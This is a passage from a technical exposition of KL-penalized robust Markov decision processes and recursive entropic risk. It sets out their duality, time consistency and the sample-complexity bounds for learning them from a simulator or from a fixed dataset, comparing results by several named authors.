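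The guarantee holds even if the environment chooses each q_t based on the full history. The agent's guarantee falls by λ for each unit of discounted divergence from p, as in a single gamble.

### When the agent randomizes

Andrzej Ruszczyński had already defined the Markov risk measure, a recursive risk criterion for decision processes, in 2010. It agrees with the recursion above for deterministic policies but differs for randomized ones. For a randomized policy, Zhang and colleagues compute the entropic value of each action separately and then average over the agent's choice. The Markov risk measure mixes the actions' next-state distributions first and then computes the risk of the mixture, so it counts the agent's own randomization as a source of risk.

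Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one that leads for certain to a state worth 1 and one that leads for certain to a state worth 0. With λ = 0.5, Zhang and colleagues' formula values the next step at 0.5, while the Markov risk measure values it at 0.283, the value of the bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn. In robust terms, nature can't change the outcome of either action in Zhang and colleagues' version, because each action has only one possible outcome under p. Under the Markov risk measure, nature can bias the coin, and it lowers the chance of the good action to 0.119.

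The optimal values still coincide under the KL penalty. Because −log is convex, the entropic value of a mixture is at most the average of the separate entropic values, and so at most the largest. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal under either criterion, and the two criteria are equal for deterministic policies. Zhang and colleagues note that this result can fail for other risk measures, such as mean semi-deviation, and for objectives that reward random policies.

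They don't let nature change the agent's randomization over actions, so that the penalty depends only on the state and action. The robust form of a Markov risk measure generally has an uncertainty set that depends on the agent's policy, unlike that of a robust MDP. With their choice, gradient ascent on the action probabilities also converges to an optimal policy if every state always has a positive probability of being visited, while for Markov risk measures it may stop at a suboptimal policy. The drawback is that the value of a randomized policy can't be written as a time-consistent dynamic risk measure of the total reward.

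### Adding up the penalties

Without the adversary, the recursion is called recursive entropic risk. Write ρ(X) for the entropic risk value of X with parameter β = 1/λ. As Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) set it out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, the value of a policy is then

r_0 + γρ( r_1 + γρ( r_2 + … ) ),

where each ρ uses the transition probabilities of its own step. They contrast this with the static criterion, which applies ρ once to the total reward.

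With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the two are equal. To see why, fix a deterministic policy. Let P be the distribution over whole trajectories τ when transitions follow p, and let Q be the one that results from nature's choices. The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, so

log( Q(τ)/P(τ) ) = Σ log( q_t(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) / p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) ).

Averaging over trajectories drawn from Q gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

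KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ Σ KL( q_t(·|s_t, a_t) ‖ p(·|s_t, a_t) ) ].

With γ = 1, nature's penalties therefore add up to λ KL(Q‖P), and the many-step game becomes a one-step game over trajectories with the total reward R as its payoff. One-step duality gives its value as −λ log E_P[exp(−R/λ)], which is the static criterion. We can check this from the recursion, which is now exp(−V(s)/λ) = exp(−r/λ) · E_p[exp(−V(s′)/λ)]. Expanding it over all the steps gives E_P[exp(−R/λ)].

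For example, when λ = 0.5, two independent plays of the gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 are worth 2 × 0.753 = 1.506 by either formula. A single play for a prize of 2 is worth only 1.075, because nature can take away the whole prize by changing one transition.

### What discounting changes

Under discounting, the static criterion multiplies a later payoff by γ before taking its entropic value, while recursive entropic risk multiplies by γ afterwards. The order makes no difference for a credal set, whose value scales with the payoffs. The KL-penalized hypothesis is non-crisp because its value does not scale this way, and the two criteria differ for the same reason.

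If ρ_β denotes the entropic value at parameter β, then by definition ρ_β(γX) = γρ_{γβ}(X). The static criterion therefore behaves like a recursion whose risk parameter shrinks from β to γβ to γ²β, while recursive entropic risk uses β at every step.

A process with two transitions shows what this does to choices. The first transition is certain and brings no reward. After it the agent chooses between a gamble, whose next state pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and a next state that pays 0.85 for certain. Nothing follows. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the values are:

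| When the agent compares | Criterion | Gamble | Sure 0.85 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Recursive | 0.188 | 0.213 | Sure |
| At the start | Static | 0.219 | 0.213 | Gamble |
| After the first transition | Recursive | 0.376 | 0.425 | Sure |
| After the first transition | Static, applied afresh | 0.421 | 0.425 | Sure |

At the start, the static agent plans to gamble. One step later it has learned nothing, but it prefers the sure payoff because the prize is discounted less and is therefore larger relative to λ. With γ = 1, the gamble would be worth 0.753 and the sure payoff 0.85 in every row, so the agent would never change its plan.

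The static agent can stick to its plan if it keeps track of time and uses γ^t·β at step t. Its best action then depends on both the state and the time step, and it becomes nearly risk-neutral in the long run. Zhang and colleagues thought it unclear whether exponential utility, which ranks policies as the static criterion does, has a robust interpretation with discounting and an infinite horizon. The chain rule for KL divergence gives one for deterministic policies. The static value is the minimum over nature's choices of the expected discounted reward plus λ times the undiscounted sum of KL divergences. Rewards at step t are weighted by γ^t while the penalty keeps its full weight, so nature has less and less incentive to depart from p. In the KL-penalized robust MDP, rewards and penalties are discounted at the same rate, so this incentive does not fade over time.

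### Time consistency and dynamic variational preferences

Economists call the recursive form of variational preferences dynamic variational preferences. At each date, the agent's value is its current utility plus the discounted minimum, over distributions q for the next state, of the expected continuation value under q plus a penalty on q. The KL-penalized robust MDP is the case in which the penalty is λ KL(q‖p(·|s, a)).

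Such preferences are time consistent. If two plans begin with the same action and the first is at least as good as the second after every possible next state, then the first is at least as good now, because the one-step value is monotone in the continuation values. In the table, the static criterion violates this when it is reapplied at each date. It ranks the gamble above the sure payoff at the start, but ranks the sure payoff above the gamble after the only possible next state.

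The recursion also defines one belief about whole trajectories, and this is what qualifies it as a hypothesis in the infra-Bayesian sense. For a fixed policy, give each trajectory distribution Q the cost

C(Q) = λ Σ γ^(t+1) E_Q[KL(q_t‖p)].

If K_n is the KL divergence between Q and P over the first n transitions only, the chain rule makes the expected divergence of the n-th transition equal to K_n − K_{n−1}. Regrouping the sum then gives

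C(Q) = λ(1−γ) · ( γK_1 + γ²K_2 + γ³K_3 + … ).

Each K_n is convex and lower semicontinuous in Q, so C is too. The pairs (Q, b) with b ≥ C(Q) therefore form a closed convex set that contains (P, 0). With finitely many states, the space of trajectories is compact, so this set is an infradistribution. Its value for the total discounted reward is the penalized value of the policy. Every minimal point (Q, C(Q)) has total weight 1, so the hypothesis is C-additive. Unless all transitions under the policy are deterministic, some of these points have C(Q) > 0, so the hypothesis is also non-crisp. The one-step hypothesis has the same two properties.

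An agent that has seen the first transition could update this belief by the infra-Bayesian rule, which takes account of the payoffs on branches that didn't occur. The updated value of a plan is an increasing function of its continuation value, though usually not equal to it. The two values rank the remaining plans in the same order, so the agent can ignore the branches that didn't occur and solve the Bellman equation from its current state.

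### Matching a radius to a penalty weight

If each KL-penalized model were the same hypothesis as some KL-ball model, it would be a crisp hypothesis. Yang and colleagues' theorem pairing radii with penalty weights can look like a proof of this equivalence. For f-divergences, a family that includes KL, they first show that the penalized Bellman operator is a γ-contraction whose fixed point is the best penalized value over policies. They then compare the penalized model with the ball model.

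Fix a starting distribution μ, and suppose that p gives every next state a positive probability. At λ = 0, nature can send the agent to the worst next state every time without penalty. As λ rises, the optimal penalized value from μ rises continuously towards the optimal value of the ordinary MDP. The optimal value under a ball of radius ρ equals the ordinary value at ρ = 0 and falls continuously as ρ grows, until nature can again force the worst next state. Both values range over the same interval, so by the intermediate value theorem, each radius has a λ that gives the same optimal value from μ, and each λ has such a radius.

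The statement needs a small correction for large radii. If the ball's radius is at least log 10 ≈ 2.303, nature can make the agent lose the 0.9 gamble for certain, so the gamble is worth 0. No positive λ gives a value that low, so the theorem should allow λ = 0 for these radii instead of claiming that a positive λ always exists.

Yang and colleagues introduce the result by saying that the two models' value functions are exactly the same, but they prove this only for the optimal value from μ.

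Policies from the two models can still perform similarly. Zhang and colleagues computed optimal penalized policies on a ring of 14 states with different rewards, where each move may land one state to either side of its target. When the probability of a miss was 0.01 on each side, the agent with β = 0.1 settled on a state with reward 5 in a high-risk zone, and the agent with β = 1 settled in a medium-risk zone. At 0.15, the agent with β = 1 went to a low-risk zone. Against the worst kernel in a KL ball, the penalized policies generally did about as well as a policy optimized for such a ball, and sometimes better when the test ball was much larger than the one assumed in the optimization.

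A small example shows how much can differ behind a matched value. The agent starts in state x or state y with equal probability. In x it can only play the 0.9 gamble for a prize of 1. In y it can play the same gamble for a prize of 0.5 or take a sure 0.4. (The payoffs arrive one step later, and since γ then multiplies every value in both models, we can leave it out.) With λ = 0.5, the matching KL ball has a radius of about 0.068:

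| | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Ball, ρ ≈ 0.068 |
|---|---|---|
| Value from x | 0.753 | 0.774 |
| Gamble in y | 0.421 | 0.387 |
| Sure payoff in y | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Choice in y | Gamble | Sure payoff |
| Average over x and y | 0.587 | 0.587 |

The optimal values from the starting distribution agree, as in the theorem, but the values from x and from y separately differ, and the two agents choose different actions in y.

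The match also depends on the rewards. In the penalized model, multiplying all rewards by c gives c times the value that the original rewards have with weight λ/c. So when every payoff in the example is halved, the penalized agent acts as if λ had doubled. The matching radius drops from 0.068 to 0.011, and the agent with this smaller ball now gambles in y as well. An infradistribution, however, consists of its values for all payoff functions, and the single gamble already showed that no credal set reproduces all of the penalty's values.

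## Learning from a simulator of the nominal model

The agent chooses the penalty weight λ itself, so it only has to learn the nominal kernel p. This is easiest with a simulator, because the agent doesn't have to explore, and any remaining difficulty comes from the objective.

### Estimating the kernel and solving for the value

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, analysed the most direct method:

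1. Query the simulator N times at each of the S·A state-action pairs.
2. Estimate p(s′|s, a) by the fraction of the N samples that landed in s′. Call the estimate p̂.
3. Start with Q = 0 everywhere and repeatedly apply the entropic Bellman equation with p̂ in place of p.
4. In each state, take the action with the highest Q.

Statisticians call this a plug-in method, because it treats the estimate as if it were the truth.

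Step 3 takes little computation. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring every Q within 0.1 of the exact solution for p̂, and 73 rounds are enough for the resulting policy to be within 0.1 of the best policy for p̂. More rounds can't remove the error in p̂, so Mortensen and Talebi study how large N has to be for two goals. In value learning, the agent has to estimate the best penalized value of every state-action pair to within ε. In policy learning, it has to find a policy whose penalized value is within ε of the best in every state.

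In the earlier example, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a state that it leaves for good with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the state's penalized value is 1.963. If the agent has to estimate the probability 0.1 from N samples, the standard error of its estimated value is about 1.3/√N, so 170 samples reduce it to 0.1. This case is easy, whereas the general bounds cover every possible p and contain a factor of 485 million for the same γ and λ.

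### Why the bounds are exponential

Suppose V is the true value function and the agent evaluates one step with p̂ instead of p. The one-step error is γλ |log ĥ − log h|, where h is the average of exp(−V/λ) under p and ĥ is the same average under p̂. Over many steps, the total error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error.

Because of the logarithm, accuracy depends on the relative error in ĥ. An error of 0.001 in ĥ hardly matters if h is 0.5, but it can ruin the estimate if h is 0.001. Since V can be as large as 1/(1−γ), h can be as small as e^(−β/(1−γ)), where β = 1/λ.

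Mortensen and Talebi control ĥ with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each sampled exp(−V/λ) lies between 0 and 1. The error in ĥ is then about 1/√N. Dividing by the smallest possible h gives a relative error of e^(β/(1−γ))/√N, and solving for N squares the exponential. Up to constants and logarithms, value learning therefore takes at most

S·A · e^(2β/(1−γ)) / ( ε² (1−γ)² β² )

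samples. They also proved a lower bound for every possible method, of order

S·A · e^(β/(1−γ)) / ( ε² β² ).

With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 485 million in the upper bound and 22,000 in the lower bound.

In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues kept the algorithm and improved the proof. If h is tiny, then exp(−V/λ) must be tiny for almost every next state that p produces, so the samples hardly vary and their average is much more accurate than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Writing m for the smallest possible h, the variance of a single sample is at most (1−h)(h−m). Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, then removes one of the two exponential factors, and the bound for value learning becomes

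S·A · e^(β/(1−γ)) / ( ε² (1−γ)² β² ).

This applies when ε is small. The exponential part of the upper bound now matches the lower bound, but the two bounds still differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. For policy learning, the upper bound has a further factor of min(S, γ²/(1−γ)²), so the total gap is a factor of 8,100 when γ = 0.9 and there are at least 81 states.

Theorists closed the corresponding gap between the upper and lower bounds for ordinary MDPs by analyzing how the variance of the total reward builds up along a trajectory. That analysis relies on the total being a plain sum of rewards, but the recursive entropic value is not such a sum. Mortensen and Talebi don't know whether the upper bound, the lower bound or both can be tightened.

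The newer theorem also has larger constants. It gives a smaller number than the older one only if β/(1−γ) is above about 2.8.

### One rare transition

The lower bound comes from a simple family of MDPs with two absorbing states, a good one with reward 1 per step and a bad one with reward 0. Every other state-action pair has reward 0 and leads directly to one of these two states. The agent only has to learn how likely each pair is to lead to the bad state, and Mortensen and Talebi set that probability to about e^(−β/(1−γ)).

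With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the good state is worth 10 and the bad transition happens once in about 22,000 tries. An ordinary agent can practically ignore this transition, since it lowers the value of the pair only from 9 to 8.9996. The penalized agent can't ignore it, because moving to the bad state loses 10 in value and the KL penalty for making the move more likely is small enough that nature raises its probability to one half. The penalized value is 0.9 · (10 − log 2) ≈ 8.38. If the true probability were twice as high, at one in 11,000, the value would be 8.01.

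So the agent has to accurately estimate the frequency of an event that it sees once in 22,000 samples. To get the standard error of the value down to 0.02 with the plug-in method, it needs to see the bad transition about 500 times, which takes around 11 million samples of this state-action pair. An ordinary agent's standard error would be 0.06 after a single sample.

The proof compares two MDPs that differ only in the probability of the bad transition at one state-action pair. Their values differ by more than 2ε, so no single estimate is within ε of both, and an agent with too few samples can't tell which MDP it is in. Samples from one pair carry no information about any other, so the requirement applies to each pair separately, which gives the factor S·A. The constants are loose. For the pair above, with ε = 0.02 and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem rules out only sample sizes below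 about 55,000.

For policy learning, Mortensen and Talebi add an action with a known probability of reaching the good state, and the agent faces the same difficulty in finding out whether some other action is slightly safer.

### A fixed penalty weight and a growing horizon

For any particular γ and λ the upper bound is finite, so an agent with a simulator can learn any KL-penalized hypothesis of this kind to any accuracy. The trouble is how fast the bound grows. This is the factor e^(β/(1−γ)) for three ways of setting the risk parameter:

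| γ | Effective horizon | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 1−γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 485 million | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 22,000 | 2.7 |

If λ stays fixed, even at a value that looks mild, the worst case becomes intractable once the horizon is long enough. λ has to grow in proportion to the effective horizon to keep the bound polynomial.

The table overstates the effect of β at a given γ, because the bounds also divide by β². It is fairer to compare the upper bound with its own limit as β goes to zero. With γ = 0.9, the leading term is about 220 times that limit for β = 1 and only 9% above it for β = 0.1. The limit is of order S·A/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), which is one factor of the effective horizon worse than the best result for ordinary MDPs. So with β = 1−γ, learning the value takes at most about one factor of the horizon more samples than in an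 ordinary MDP. The lower bound is empty once β is below (1−γ) log 3, including at β = 1−γ, although the problem surely doesn't get easier than an ordinary MDP as β goes to zero.

An agent that lets λ grow with the horizon gives up protection against larger departures from the nominal model. The penalized value is at most the ordinary value, which is at most 1/(1−γ). When nature plays its best reply, the penalized value equals the expected discounted rewards, which are nonnegative, plus λ times the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences. That sum is therefore at most 1/(λ(1−γ)) = β/(1−γ), which is the exponent in the bounds.

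With β = 1, nature's average departure from p can therefore be as large as about 1 nat (a natural-log unit) per step, however long the horizon. With β = 1−γ, the whole discounted sum is at most 1 nat. When γ = 0.99, that averages at most about 0.01 nats per step, enough to move a fair coin to 57% heads. At least in the worst case, an agent that guards against a constant departure per step needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon.

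Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so it squares the exponential factor in the sample size. This happens because the hypothesis is non-crisp. For a credal set, doubling both the rewards and the tolerated error leaves the learning problem unchanged.

Mortensen and Talebi also ran the method on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which an agent can collect a small reward at the left end of a row of states or try to reach a large one at the right end. They used eight states, γ = 0.95, β values of 0, 1 and 1.25, 10 to 100 samples per pair, and 1,000 runs per setting. The agent needed more samples to find a good policy as β rose, and noticeably more at 1.25 than at 1. This fits the theory, but three values of β and at most 1,600 samples are far too few to distinguish exponential growth from other steep growth.

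### A different penalty, without the exponential

Yang and colleagues proved bounds for penalized robust MDPs in 2023 that are polynomial in the horizon, and it would be easy to read them as covering the KL penalty, since much of their paper deals with f-divergences in general. But the statistical theorem, their Theorem 3.2, is about one particular f-divergence, the χ² divergence

χ²(q‖p) = Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x).

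With λ as the weight on this divergence, the plug-in estimate of the best penalized value is within ε once the number of samples reaches about

S·A · max{ 1/(λ²(1−γ)⁴), λ² } / ( ε² (1−γ)² ).

For a fixed λ and a long horizon, the upper bound on the number of samples is S·A/(λ²ε²(1−γ)⁶), which is large but not exponential. The lower bound for the same case is of order λ·S·A/(ε²(1−γ)²), so the gap between the two bounds is wide.

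The difference comes from nature's best reply. Under the KL penalty, nature can multiply the probability of a bad transition by as much as e^(β/(1−γ)). Under the χ² penalty, the multiplier is linear in the payoffs and never exceeds 1 + 1/(2λ(1−γ)). In the MDP with the rare bad transition, with λ = 1, nature can raise that transition's probability from one in 22,000 to one half under the KL penalty, but only to about six in 22,000 under the χ² penalty. The value under the χ² penalty therefore drops by roughly 0.001, and the agent needs only a crude estimate of the probability.

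The χ² result shows that non-crispness alone doesn't force an exponential number of samples. Like the KL version, the χ²-penalized value is a minimum of expected payoffs plus a convex penalty that takes finite positive values, so it is also a variational preference and a non-crisp infradistribution. The exponential requirement comes from the KL penalty, which lets nature make a very unlikely event likely at a small penalty.

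Yang and colleagues also gave an algorithm that never stores an estimate of p. It is a form of Q-learning, which updates a table of Q values from one sample at a time. Between updates, it runs stochastic gradient steps on an extra variable for each state-action pair to work out nature's reply. The memory it needs grows with S·A instead of S²·A. For χ², it takes on the order of

S·A · max{ 1/(λ²(1−γ)⁴), λ² } / ( ε⁴ (1−γ)⁷ )

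samples, so halving the tolerated error costs sixteen times the data.

The theorem behind this also covers other divergences, with constants that depend on the divergence, and Yang and colleagues work them out for χ². For KL the constants are exponential, because the extra variable ranges from λ to λ + 1/(1−γ), and at the top of that range the gradient from a single sample can be as large as e^(β/(1−γ)) − 1. Replacing the ball with a penalty does bound the gradients, as they intended, but for KL the bound can be very large.

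Yang and colleagues ran experiments on a chain of ten states. The agent earns 1 per step until it reaches the last state, where it stays and earns nothing. In every other state, it chooses between two actions with opposite odds of moving on. They set γ = 0.9 and varied λ from 0.5 to 10. Judging by the step sizes, these runs also used χ². With 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the plug-in estimate was more accurate for small λ than for large, in line with their lower bound, which rises with λ. The algorithm without a stored model showed the opposite pattern, with larger final errors for small λ. They attribute this to the gradient steps, whose errors grow like 1/λ.

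### KL balls and the smallest transition probability

How much of the difficulty is due to the penalty, and how much to the KL divergence? The KL ball allows a comparison, because it uses the same divergence and is crisp. Its worst-case value has a dual form that contains the entropic value:

min { E_q[V] : KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ } = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ }.

In the ball, λ isn't fixed in advance. It adjusts to the payoffs, and doubling V doubles the best λ.

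According to Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, the first bounds for KL balls had a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)). Later proofs replaced it with a dependence on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in p, and the best bound before theirs was S·A/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²). They improved on this and proved lower bounds for all radii. In this table, every entry is a multiple of S·A/ε², without constants and logarithms:

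| Model | Samples that suffice | Samples that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1/(1−γ)³ |
| KL penalty, value learning | e^(β/(1−γ)) / (β²(1−γ)²) | e^(β/(1−γ)) / β² |
| χ² penalty, value learning, λ fixed, long horizon | 1/(λ²(1−γ)⁶) | λ/(1−γ)² |
| KL ball, ρ between 1 and log(1/p_min) | 1/(p_min(1−γ)³) + e^ρ/(1−γ)⁴ | The larger of ρe^ρ/(1−γ)⁴ and ρ²/(p_min(1−γ)²) |

For very small balls, with ρ below both (1−γ)² and p_min, Wang and colleagues show that the robust problem has the same sample complexity rate as the ordinary one. If ρ is at least log(1/p_min), nature can send the agent to the worst possible next state every time, so the agent only needs to learn which next states are possible. About S·A/p_min samples are enough for that, regardless of ε.

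For a KL ball of fixed radius, the sample complexity has no factor exponential in the horizon, but rare transitions still increase it. If p_min is one in 22,000, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 1, the lower bound is about 2,200 times the ordinary rate, so a crisp hypothesis can also be very hard to learn.

We can also bound the samples for the KL penalty in terms of p_min. With N samples per pair, the relative error in each estimated transition probability is at most about 1/√(N·p_min), up to logarithms. Since h is a weighted sum with these probabilities as its weights, the relative error in ĥ is no larger than the largest of theirs. This gives a bound for small ε of

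S·A / ( p_min · ε² (1−γ)² β² ),

which is the bound of Bahrami and colleagues with 1/p_min in place of the exponential. Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies. The new one covers policy learning without an extra factor, because it controls the error for all value functions at once. As β grows, it falls until it reaches about S·A/p_min, the figure for the largest balls.

In the example with the 0.1 chance of leaving, a factor of 10 thus replaces the exponential factor of 485 million. The lower-bound MDPs are hard because they contain transitions with probability e^(−β/(1−γ)), and the agent faces the full exponential only if some transitions are that rare. Real problems may well have such transitions, and the agent can't be sure from a modest number of samples that they are absent.

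Transitions that are rarer still affect the two models very differently. Suppose the good state is worth 10 more than the bad one, and the bad transition has a probability of one in a billion. With a ball of radius 1, nature can raise this probability to 5.9%, which lowers the value of the next step by about 0.59. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, nature raises it only to about one in 45,000, and the loss is about 0.00002. The penalized agent can therefore treat the transition as impossible, but the agent with the ball has to learn about an event that occurs on average once in a billion samples.

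## Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent has N logged records (s, a, s′) and can't collect more. Each s′ follows p(·|s, a), and the state-action pairs follow a distribution μ that depends on whoever produced the log. The agent knows the reward function and must use the records to find a policy with a high penalized value.

If the log contains every pair equally often, the problem is almost the same as learning from a simulator, and the plug-in method works. But a log may contain few or no records of some pairs, and many problems have too many states to count transitions for each pair. For large state spaces, Zhang and colleagues proposed robust fitted-Z iteration, which fits a function to the data without estimating p.

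### Why ordinary regression loses the penalty

The standard method for ordinary MDPs is fitted Q-iteration. For each record, the agent computes the target r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) from its current estimate of Q. It then fits a new Q to these targets by least squares. Least squares finds the average target for each state-action pair, which is the right-hand side of the ordinary Bellman equation, so one sampled next state per record is enough.

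In the penalized Bellman equation, the logarithm sits outside the average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/β) log E_p[ exp(−β max Q(s′, a′)) ].

If each regression target uses only one sampled next state s′, the term −(1/β) log exp(−βV(s′)) is just V(s′), so the regression returns the ordinary value. For the 0.9 gamble with λ = 0.5, it would converge to 0.9 instead of 0.753, however large the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues therefore learn the average inside the logarithm, Z(s, a) = E_p[exp(−β max Q(s′, a′))]. Since Q = r − (γ/β) log Z, this variable has a Bellman equation of its own:

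Z(s, a) = E_p[ exp( −β max over a′ of { r(s′, a′) − (γ/β) log Z(s′, a′) } ) ].

The average is now outermost, and the logarithm applies only to the agent's current guess at Z. In the gamble, the target is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 after a win and 1 after a loss. The targets average 0.222, and −0.5 · log 0.222 gives the correct 0.753. The full method is:

1. Choose a class F of candidate functions, such as neural networks of a given size, and start with Z = 1 everywhere.
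2. For each record i, compute the target y_i, which is the expression inside E_p[…] above, using s′_i and the current Z.
3. Replace Z with the function Z′ in F that minimizes the loss (1/N) Σ ( Z′(s_i, a_i) − y_i )².
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, take the action with the highest r − (γ/β) log Z in each state.

### The error bound

Theorem 5, the guarantee for this method, needs three assumptions. The first is concentrability, which means that the log covers every state-action pair the agent might encounter. Formally, let ν be the distribution over state-action pairs at any time step, under any policy and any kernel from a set of plausible choices by nature. There must be a single constant C such that ν(s, a) ≤ C·μ(s, a) for all such ν and all pairs. The second is approximate completeness, which requires that for every Z in F, the right side of the Z equation is within ε_c of some function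 in F, in root-mean-square difference under μ. The third is that every function in F lies between e^(−β/(1−γ)) and 1, the range of the true Z.

Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the penalized value of the learned policy falls short of the best by at most

2γ^K/(1−γ)² + (γ/β) · e^(β/(1−γ)) · 2C/(1−γ)² · ( 4√(2 log|F|/N) + 5√(2 log(8/δ)/N) + ε_c ),

on average over starting states. The first term is the price of stopping after K rounds. The two square roots are the statistical error for a class with |F| members. The completeness error ε_c doesn't shrink with more data, and the exponential factor magnifies it. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, an ε_c of one in a million adds about 4C to the bound, although no value can exceed 10.

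When ε_c = 0, a gap of ε requires a number of records of order

C² · ( e^(β/(1−γ))/β )² · log|F| / ( (1−γ)⁴ ε² ).

Zhang and colleagues compare this bound with C·log|F|/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for ordinary offline learning under similar assumptions. The penalized bound has an extra factor of C and the squared exponential factor.

The printed argument needs two repairs. First, the proof bounds the mean squared error of the regression, then uses the same bound for its square root. Taking the square root of the bound gives an error that shrinks like N^(−1/4). For a finite class with ε_c = 0, a standard sharper bound on least squares restores the 1/√N rate with different constants. Second, the definition of concentrability lets nature move only a KL distance of β from p at each state-action pair, but nature's best reply can move up to β/(1−γ). In the lower-bound MDP of the simulator section, with γ = 0.9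 and β = 1, nature raises a probability from one in 22,000 to one half, a divergence of about 4.3. The theorem therefore needs concentrability over all kernels within β/(1−γ) of p.

### Very small and very large β

The squared factor is smallest at β = 1−γ. With γ = 0.9, it is about 12,000 at β = 0.01, 740 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 1. The increases on either side of the minimum have different causes, and only the one at large β reflects a real difficulty.

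The increase at large β happens for the same reason as in the plug-in method. The logarithm magnifies errors in Z when Z is tiny, and the proof allows for the smallest possible Z. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the exponential was intrinsic. Mortensen and Talebi's later lower bound for learning with a simulator partly answers this. The bound also applies to fixed datasets, because an agent with a simulator could generate any such dataset itself. One factor of e^(β/(1−γ)) in the sample size is therefore unavoidable in the worst case.

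Bahrami and colleagues removed the second factor for the plug-in method by bounding the variance of the samples. It isn't clear that this works with function approximation, because a fit that minimizes the average squared error may have a large relative error at pairs with small Z if that slightly reduces the error elsewhere.

The bound's increase at small β comes from the proof, since the problem itself becomes an ordinary MDP as β goes to zero. The factor 1/β appears when the proof converts an error in Z into an error in Q. The proof uses only that the targets lie between 0 and 1, but at small β they all lie in an interval of width about β/(1−γ) just below 1, so the regression error shrinks in proportion to β. With ε_c = 0, using this narrower interval replaces 1/β with 1/(1−γ), and the bound stays finite as β goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues advise keeping β on the scale of 1−γ. Their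 bound is a good reason to avoid a much larger β, but not a smaller one.

### A test on 100 states

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a ring of 100 states, a larger version of their 14-state ring. The function Z was a neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 32 units, and each round used batches of gradient descent instead of minimizing exactly. A typical run of 2,000 rounds with 500 batches each took about five hours.

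The learned policy's gap to the best penalized value fell close to zero. Its worst-case reward over KL balls of various sizes was also higher than that of the best risk-neutral policy, by a wider margin at larger β. Training was less stable at larger β, and the results depended on careful tuning of the learning rate and batch size. With 100 states and three actions, an agent could count transitions instead, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not that it scales to problems where counting fails.

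### What the log has to cover

Concentrability is defined in terms of nature's kernels, even though none of the data came from them, because nature's replies determine which state-action pairs matter. He et al. call the resulting shortage of data at states that are rare under p an information deficit.

If a log of the lower-bound MDP is recorded by running a policy under p, at most about one record in 22,000 comes from the bad state. Nature sends the agent there half the time, so C is at least 11,000. The bound contains C², which multiplies the 485 million by at least another 121 million. If the log instead contains every state-action pair equally often, C is at most S·A for every possible adversary, because no probability exceeds 1.

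The condition becomes more demanding as λ falls or the horizon grows, so a more cautious hypothesis requires a log with broader coverage. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, nature can move up to 10 nats from p, which is enough to make any transition certain if its probability under p is at least one in 22,000.

The agent also can't verify the condition from the log. If a pair has a bad transition with probability 1 in 22,000, a log with 1,000 records of that pair has a 96% chance of containing no example of the transition. In that case, the agent would value the pair at 9, when its penalized value is 8.38.

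Zhang and colleagues leave open whether robust learning needs concentrability. Some problems require less. For example, if the agent knew in advance that the bad state was absorbing and gave no reward, it would need no data from that state.

### Other penalties, and data from acting

Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, extended fitted iteration to a wide class of divergences. Each divergence D comes from a convex function φ, and their method uses the dual formula

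min over q of { E_q[V] + λ D(q‖p) } = max over η of { η − λ E_p[ φ*( (η − V)/λ ) ] },

where φ* is the convex conjugate of φ. The right side involves only p, so a log from p is enough for any of these penalties. For KL, the best η has an explicit formula and the right side becomes the entropic value, which is why fitted-Z iteration needs only one class of functions. For most other divergences, the agent has to learn η at every pair, so Panaganti and colleagues add a second class G. Their error bound is of order

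√(log(|F||G|)) / ( c(λ) (1−γ)³ √N ),

where c(λ) depends on the divergence. For KL, it must hide an exponential dependence on the horizon, or the bound would contradict the simulator lower bound. The log must still cover all policies and all the relevant kernels.

They weaken this requirement in a hybrid setting, where the agent has a log and can also act in the nominal environment. The log then only has to cover the pairs that the best robust policy visits under p. The result covers only the total-variation penalty, λ times half the summed absolute differences between q and p. Under this penalty, nature's best response is to move probability from every state worth more than V_min + λ to the worst state, where V_min is the lowest value. He and colleagues note that this analysis also relies on fail states, which give no reward and lead only to one another. If nature sends the agent to a fail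 state, the agent has nothing to learn there. The KL adversary instead raises the probability of every next state worth less than the entropic value, and some of those may be rare states where the agent still has decisions to make.

### Pessimism about thin data

Tang, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, reduced the coverage requirement without further interaction. They use episodes of H steps and assume that every next-state distribution is a mixture of d unknown distributions with known weights φ_i(s, a). Nature may change the d distributions but not the weights, and its penalty is the average of the distributions' divergences under the same weights.

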